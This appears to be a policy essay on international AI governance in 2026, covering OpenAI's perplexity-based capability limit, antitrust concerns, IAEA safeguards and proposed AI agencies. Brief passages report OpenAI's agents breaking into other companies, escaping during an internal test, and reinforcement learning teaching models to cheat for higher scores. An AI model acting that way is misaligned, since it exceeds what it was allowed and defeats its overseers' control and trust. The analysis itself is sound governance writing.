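On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it in stages. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before each increase.

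Altman and Brockman would apply the limit even to a perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This position departs significantly from early work on friendly AI, which aimed to make a superintelligence safe by giving it the right goals.

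A limit needs a measurement. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, one takes the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, and calculates

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N)

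where n = N. Suppose a model gave three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores are better, the laboratories would be agreeing on a floor, and none of them could go below it without showing adequate safeguards.

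Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that an outside assessor can recalculate, as long as everyone uses the same text and counts words the same way. Tests of particular skills quickly go out of date as models master them.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections:

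- Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. An agent that can plan a long task may predict text no better than one that can't.
- Companies could easily game it. With a floor, cheating means looking worse than you are, and a company might do that by leaving out of the training data the kind of text that the test uses.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward instead of by predicting text. A company could make a model much more capable this way without its perplexity falling.

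The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for a higher score, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into other companies. A badly chosen limit could steer the industry towards reinforcement learning, the riskier method. Perplexity also has no obvious human scale. Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even the models of that time beat people at this task, so perplexity alone does not show how far a model exceeds people at anything else.

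The laboratories could answer these objections by combining perplexity with a cap on reinforcement learning and tests of what models can do. The proposal would then no longer be simple, and the companies would have more to argue about. Still, two fierce competitors got further than the signatories of the 2017 Asilomar principles ever did, because they were discussing in public which number to limit.

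### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. One company may delay a model on its own, but if two agree to delay together, they start to resemble a cartel. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap work would be dangerous, but the court did not accept safety as an excuse for avoiding competition.

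Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) on 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's essay. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk had responded favourably to the essay, but praising a rival's idea is weak evidence of an agreement. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could discourage the companies from cooperating on a slowdown, because their lawyers will want executives to say less to each other and in public.

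Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since they could be talking about different things. OpenAI can bring in assessors, improve its tests or hold back a model without asking anyone. Amodei's second step, a joint limit on the rate of progress, is the part that most resembles a cartel. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

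The remedy in the payoff table also carries a legal risk. If the members of an agreement punished a company for cheating by refusing to deal with it, that company could sue them for organising a boycott.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the answers of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products could easily move on to prices. Guidance would clarify what the government is unlikely to prosecute, but subscribers could still sue. A limit set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

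## How the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and enforces

The IAEA, the model for Barrat's partnership, checks nuclear material in about 190 countries. Its inspectors can find that a country has broken its promises, but only the UN Security Council or individual governments can punish the country. The agency has missed some secret nuclear programmes and detected others that nobody then managed to stop.

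### The Baruch Plan

The United States first proposed a much more ambitious system, in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the US at the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could run safer activities themselves, but the authority would license and inspect them.

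The idea came from a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write for the State Department. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant has to work out what its owner intends. If only the international authority may own such plants, any national plant is a violation, so the inspector only has to find it.

Baruch added swift penalties that no country could veto, and under his plan the US would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted countries to destroy their weapons first and refused to give up its veto. Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

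### Technology in return for inspection

In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower suggested a weaker body that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The agency's founding Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), came into force in July 1957. The agency has to spread the benefits of atomic energy and also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

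Promoting nuclear power conflicts with the agency's inspection work, because every reactor it promotes is another one to inspect. But governments that would otherwise never have let foreign inspectors in agreed to do so in exchange for reactors, fuel and training.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended the bargain in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not require those five to accept inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

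Barrat wanted one body to share ideas and, later, to inspect. The IAEA does both, but its Statute makes most of the sharing voluntary. A member "should" supply whatever information it judges helpful, but must hand over only the scientific results of projects the agency has assisted. Inspectors may not reveal industrial secrets they learn in their work, which partly answers Barrat's own worry about secrecy.

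The Statute also kept a small part of Baruch's plan by allowing members to deposit nuclear material with the agency, which stores it and passes it on to others. Governments have made little use of this provision, although the agency has kept a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the agency's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. For a country with a full agreement, the process runs as follows:

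1. **Declaration.** The government lists all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material could leave.
2. **Material accounts.** Each operator records what arrives, what leaves and what remains. The government sends these accounts to the agency.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors seal containers that nobody needs to open and point cameras at places where material could move. This gives them what they call continuity of knowledge, so they need not measure everything again at each visit.
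4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the accounts with what is there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They go more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb: monthly for highly enriched uranium, but about once a year for ordinary reactor fuel.
5. **Evaluation.** Analysts compare the findings with the declaration, satellite images and trade records. Every year the agency draws a conclusion about each country.
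6. **Report to the Board of Governors.** If a country cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's director general tells the Board, on which 35 countries sit. The Board decides by majority vote whether the country has failed to comply.
7. **Referral to the Security Council.** The Board reports the country to the Council, which can order it to comply and impose sanctions.

No country has a veto on the Board. The outgoing Board reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the rest.

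The agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 and drew full conclusions for 175 of 190 states. The other 15 still had an older type of agreement for countries with very little nuclear material, and these agreements limit what inspectors can verify, according to an IAEA release on that year's work.

### A worked material balance

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium. It receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, so it should finish with 410 kg. Inspectors measure 404 kg. The amount unaccounted for is

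opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 400 + 60 − 50 − 404 = 6 kg

The agency compares such a figure with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. A shortfall of 6 kg is below this, but an operator who took 6 kg every year would have enough within two years.

The significance of the missing 6 kg depends on how accurately the inspectors can measure. Suppose the whole balance has a standard error of 2.4 kg, so an honest plant's result would fall within 2.4 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time. If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 3.9 kg. The missing 6 kg exceeds this threshold and raises an alarm. An honest plant would show a shortfall that large only about once in 160 balances.

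| Standard error | Alarm threshold | Does 6 kg raise an alarm? | Chance of noticing a real loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg | 3.9 kg | Yes | 95% |
| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | No | 64% |
| 8 kg | 13.2 kg | No | 26% |

A standard error of 2.4 kg is about the largest that lets inspectors detect a loss of 8 kg 95% of the time without raising more false alarms. The threshold is also a choice. If inspectors raised an alarm only at three standard errors, or 7.2 kg, to avoid accusing honest operators, they would miss the same 6 kg.

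An alarm starts an investigation. The cause may be a misread scale or plutonium stuck inside the pipes. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant was about 200 kg short of plutonium after 25 years of operation. The authorities later explained most of the gap by correcting their estimates of how much plutonium had entered the plant and how much had left as waste.

Errors also grow with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its balance is uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone cannot protect such a plant, so inspectors rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

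### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounting of declared nuclear material would not have revealed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council let its inspectors go anywhere in Iraq.

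The Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors three important powers:

- **More information.** The government also declares its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and related research that uses no nuclear material.
- **More access.** Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there.
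- **Environmental samples.** They can wipe surfaces in many more places. A wipe can pick up uranium particles too small to see, and these show how far somebody enriched the uranium even after a thorough cleaning.

The Additional Protocol, in force in more than 140 countries, lets inspectors look for evidence of undeclared nuclear material. In a country without it, the agency can normally conclude only that the declared material is still in peaceful use.

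The inspectors' later work in Iraq deserves more credit than it usually gets. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The US and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search afterwards supported the agency's finding.

### North Korea and Syria

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors noticed a discrepancy almost immediately, because samples showed that the country had separated plutonium several times and so probably had more. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites. In 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

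A deal with the US froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed nuclear sanctions only after that test.

Syria built a reactor in the desert near Dair Alzour without the agency's knowledge. Israel bombed it in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building before it let inspectors in the following June. They still found uranium particles. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action.

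### Iran before the war

Iran kept an enrichment programme secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the agency inspected the sites, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council, whose sanctions led to negotiations. Under the resulting 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief.

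This is the best example of the system working as its designers hoped, but it did not last. The US withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran then exceeded those limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Wasil concludes that such agreements are sensitive to changes of political leadership. A country also has less reason to accept a new agreement if it complied with the last one and lost the benefits anyway.

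The agency had also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution in which it found that Iran had failed to comply since 2019. Among other things, the accounts for experiments with uranium metal between 1995 and 2000 did not balance. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or hidden it.

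Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, and Iran responded to the resolution by announcing another enrichment site, DW reported. Inspectors planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan the next day.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the planned visit, and the US joined the attacks. Later that month, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

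The agency has since been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% usual in weapons. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock would hold between ten and eleven significant quantities. This matches a warning by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes his warning and the agency's guideline that inspectors should check such material every month.

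Inspectors regained some access for a while. In an IAEA statement (2025), Grossi said they had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the Board then passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran formally cancelled an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites. The Board was entitled to ask for this information, but its pressure left inspectors with less access than they might have had.

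A new war with the US and Israel began in February 2026, and the agency stopped all its fieldwork in Iran. The fieldwork resumed in June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station, according to another statement by Grossi (IAEA, 2026). In its annual safeguards report, the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the Iranian material it had been unable to verify.

Inspectors visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Seventeen months after the cancelled visit to the Isfahan plant, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

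The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto action by the Council. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic. Grossi repeated his request for access at a Council meeting in October, but Iran still had not granted it by mid-November.

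### Iran's case against the inspectors

An Iranian spokesman told state television that the attacks caused his country's supposed non-compliance. The attacks cannot explain the Board's original finding, which came the day before the bombing and concerned events since 2019. They better explain the missing inspections since the bombing.

Iran's ambassador to the agency has called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The article also quotes the Iranian president's offer to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The four Western governments reply, citing Grossi, that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

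Iran also wants guarantees of confidentiality, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. This concern is reasonable whatever Iran's intentions, because an inspector's report can help an enemy choose targets. A government that expects to be bombed therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide, and outsiders then cannot tell it from a government that is hiding a bomb.

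Iran may go further and leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among its leaders. Ten days later, a parliamentary committee chairman said that several bills for leaving the treaty were ready and awaiting a decision, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026). The treaty lets members withdraw at three months' notice, and the inspectors would then lose their main legal basis for entry.

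### Failures to detect and failures to enforce

| Case | Did the inspectors find it first? | What happened afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Inspectors dismantled the programme after a war |
| North Korea, 1992 | Yes | No early sanctions; it tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Israel bombed the reactor; the Security Council did nothing |
| Iran, 2002 | No, an exile group did | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
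| Iran since 2019 | Partly; they found traces of past work, but lost track of the uranium in 2025 | War and a referral to a divided Council |

Environmental sampling, satellite images and the Additional Protocol all make it harder to hide a nuclear plant than it was in 1990. They don't help to punish the state responsible, because that depends on whether the five permanent members of the Security Council agree.

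Chemical weapons inspectors have the same difficulty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send a team to a suspected site at 12 hours' notice, a stronger power than most of the IAEA's. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021 for violating the ban. Wasil reports that stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria.

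Diplomats found one way around the veto in the 2015 deal with Iran. Under its "snapback" rule, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could therefore block only continued relief from sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. Restoring the sanctions still did not get the inspectors back in, but the rule shows that governments can agree on a penalty before they know who will need protecting from it.

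The table also leaves out the countries that never tried to build a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Inspection probably helped, since a government is more likely to do without a bomb if it can see that its neighbours are too. But alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged governments, and nobody can say how much of the restraint was due to the IAEA.

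### What the agency has and what it leaves to others

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. It spends roughly €160 million of that on safeguards, or about €120,000 for each facility covered, and employs around 300 inspectors. The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority. Some members pay late. One Board member could not vote on Iran's referral because it was in arrears, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

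The agency has laboratories for analysing samples, but it does not run the world's nuclear research or power stations, and it does not license companies. Its safety standards bind a country only where that country has asked for the agency's help or agreed to apply them. Its safeguards agreements are almost all with governments, so if a company refuses an inspector access, its government has to make it comply.

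The agency does not inspect the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers. These states let inspectors into some civilian facilities but choose which ones. An AI agency that copied this exemption for the leading powers would have no right to inspect laboratories in the US and China, where developers build most frontier models.

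## Proposed designs for an international AI agency

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" may mean a panel of scientists, a standards body, an inspectorate, a shared laboratory or a treaty that limits how much computing anyone may use. These would need different members and very different powers. By early December 2026 governments had set up a scientific panel, a UN forum and a channel between the US and China for AI incidents, but no international body with the right to enter an AI laboratory.

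| Function | Older model | What an AI version would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Report what AI can do and how dangerous it is |
| Standards and certification | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Set rules and check that each country enforces them |
| Inspection | IAEA | Visit developers and test their models |
| Joint research | CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva | Study safety, or build advanced AI for its members |
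| Control of chips or training | The Baruch Plan of 1946 | Decide who may train a large model |

Much of the design work dates from 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, describes four model institutions, which cover most of the table but not control of training. Several of these researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the industry well but also had a stake in which model governments chose.

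### A panel of scientists

Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It would have no power over developers and would report on a schedule, not only after something goes wrong.

The UN has built something close to this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces the panel to an advisory body under António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. The panel released its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which every country has a voice. The report presented evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. According to a UN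 transcript, Guterres told the delegates that the panel would supply the evidence and that the Dialogue had to give the world direction.

The climate panel is a partly encouraging precedent. It published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention two years later, but emissions kept rising. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas a few companies hold the most important evidence about frontier AI. The UN's AI panel cannot compel a company to show it an unreleased model, so it may assess models that the companies have already replaced.

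### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a body with more leverage in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country must oversee civilian AI.
2. Its auditors examine the country's laws and check whether the regulator enforces them.
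3. If the country passes, the organisation certifies it.
4. Members refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if anyone used AI from those countries to make them. They can also refuse to sell those countries the chips and other inputs that AI developers need.

Suppose a country's regulator lets a developer skip the required safety tests. The auditors notice and withdraw the certificate, so a local carmaker that designs parts with the developer's model can no longer export to member countries. The carmaker now has a reason to demand a stricter regulator. Governments already use this kind of pressure against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of them.

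The scheme spares companies from foreign inspectors, which should make it easier to accept than an agency modelled on the IAEA, but it does not cover military AI. The trade penalty would be hard to apply, because a customs officer inspecting a brake disc cannot tell which model helped an engineer design it. If the US lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up much of the software they rely on.

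### Inspecting the largest developers

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement arguing that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to keep it.

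Under one proposal, companies would begin by following an international authority's rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them. Projects below a threshold would be exempt, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say. The proposal does not give a number for the threshold, name the authority's members or set a penalty for defying it.

Although OpenAI borrowed the IAEA's name, this authority would be much stronger than the IAEA, which cannot stop anyone from switching on a reactor. Its power to restrict deployment would resemble that of a national licensing office. Ho and colleagues more cautiously proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries apply them, and only "possibly" monitor compliance.

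### Research under one roof

Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would give leading safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models, much as CERN gives physicists an accelerator. Governments and companies could both contribute. The project would need no powers over outsiders, which makes it the least threatening of the proposed designs, but companies would have to trust it with their models. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence what gets built.

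The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would give access to advanced AI to countries that cannot afford it. It is the nearest AI equivalent of Eisenhower's offer of reactors and fuel, and it has the same drawback, that some of the technology it spreads could be dangerous.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a bolder plan, in which a single secure institution would develop advanced AI and its member states would forbid everyone else to do so. That rule is as simple as the Baruch Plan's, but commercial laboratories would have to close or hand over their work. Governments could have set up such a consortium much more cheaply ten years ago, before investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies.

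### A treaty against large training runs

The strictest of these designs comes from researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. Its limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

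- above 10²⁴ operations, members ban the training
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must declare the training and accept monitoring
- for further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the first limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a successor from scratch at anything near the current scale.

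Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors can monitor it. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone with a cluster small enough to go unregistered could therefore break the training ban only very slowly, or by combining several clusters.

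Members would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without this ban the limits would not last, because better training methods get more out of each computing operation and the coalition would have to keep lowering the limits. The ban may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since researchers can develop new ideas without a data centre.

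Members could use sabotage or even military force against a country that tried to build superintelligence despite the treaty. This makes the treaty more credible but also more dangerous, because a false accusation could start a war. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### What the endorsements of 2026 asked for

Altman made the comparison again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Kalak (2026), in *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence*, he proposed an organisation like the IAEA to coordinate risk assessment and transparency. In Kalak's wording, he also warned that "centralizing technology in one company or country can have disastrous consequences".

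In May, OpenAI supported a global body led by the US, with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate policy on risky uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. These functions are closer to those of a security partnership than to those of the inspectorate OpenAI described in 2023. The company may have dropped the stronger powers because it changed its mind, or because it wanted a proposal the Trump administration might accept.

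In an AFP interview published on 16 September, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, is an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga. Her comparison is loose, since the NPT lets five countries keep their weapons. In the fuller Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she wants the US and China to agree on the technology's future and acknowledges that a paralysed Security Council is a problem. She did not commit herself to changing which countries hold a veto. One of her seven rivals was Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *Ecuadorian diplomat A-Baki joins race for next UN secretary-general* (2026).

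A day later, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, made a similar appeal in Time. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as evidence that "we have governed global risks before". Üzümcü's support is notable because he has managed inspectors and seen a government obstruct them.

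On 22 September, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland and Norway were prominent in the group. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the US and China were not among them.

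### What governments have set up

World leaders now often talk about AI, but their agreements are more modest than their speeches. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The US and China agreed that month to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, after Xi Jinping visited Washington. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel could carry warnings about unsafe models and stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack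 by the other. However, it connects officials, who can pass on only what companies have told them.

Presidents Trump and Xi seem to have different reasons for talking. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

France gathered a group that includes companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November, among them Britain, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories committed themselves to:

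- a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks
- a public collection of test results, without the sensitive parts
- systems for reporting incidents and warning each other early

The developers also promised mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, and support for independent evaluators where "appropriate". The signatories would explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with incident reports, and what it should cover, but the declaration does not create a new agency. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

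Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. On 23 November, Guterres asked governments there to begin talks on a risk management framework. He wanted them to finish it within a year and set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing approaches, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot apply them alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

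Guterres repeated the request at the Security Council the next day and added that companies must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to lead nearly all of the year's work. The second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027 according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, is an obvious place to negotiate. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

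| Agreement or appeal | Did the US and China both join? | Strictest element |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February | Yes, among 86 countries | Voluntary initiatives |
| Leaders' call, 22 September | Neither | A request for mandatory testing |
| US-China channel, September | Yes | Talks about incidents |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Neither | Promises of outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms |

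The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that critics found the New Delhi text too generic to protect the public. Other texts placed stricter demands on developers, but the two governments with the most developers to regulate did not sign them.

### Is the nuclear comparison any good?

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, gave two main reasons for rejecting the comparison with nuclear weapons. First, Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear bomb does, but there was no "hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They worried that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing to minorities and poorer countries. Second, a bomb needs special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces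 that inspectors can find, whereas AI is mostly software that anyone can copy.

Afina and Lewis's point about evidence was stronger in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI's agents have since broken into other companies, and the heads of the leading laboratories have publicly asked for limits. This does not prove that AI could kill everyone, but governments don't usually wait for that sort of proof. The difference in materials is a more lasting objection. Once somebody has published a model's weights, no inspector can recall them. But training a new frontier model still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and Afina and Lewis acknowledge the need for supercomputers. An agency could concentrate on the chips, if inspectors can find and count them.

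Other proposals include a staged release of AI systems with audits and risk assessments, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Another option is an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its radio rules at regular conferences. An FDA for AI would have to supervise internal testing as well as releases, since OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. The model could cover this, because the FDA supervises trials before it approves a drug. But the FDA is a national agency, and a licence from one country does not restrain developers in other countries.

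Afina and Lewis called the IAEA "extraordinarily successful", apart from its failure in Iraq. That claim is harder to defend now that the agency has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. They were still right that an AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would look for the wrong things.

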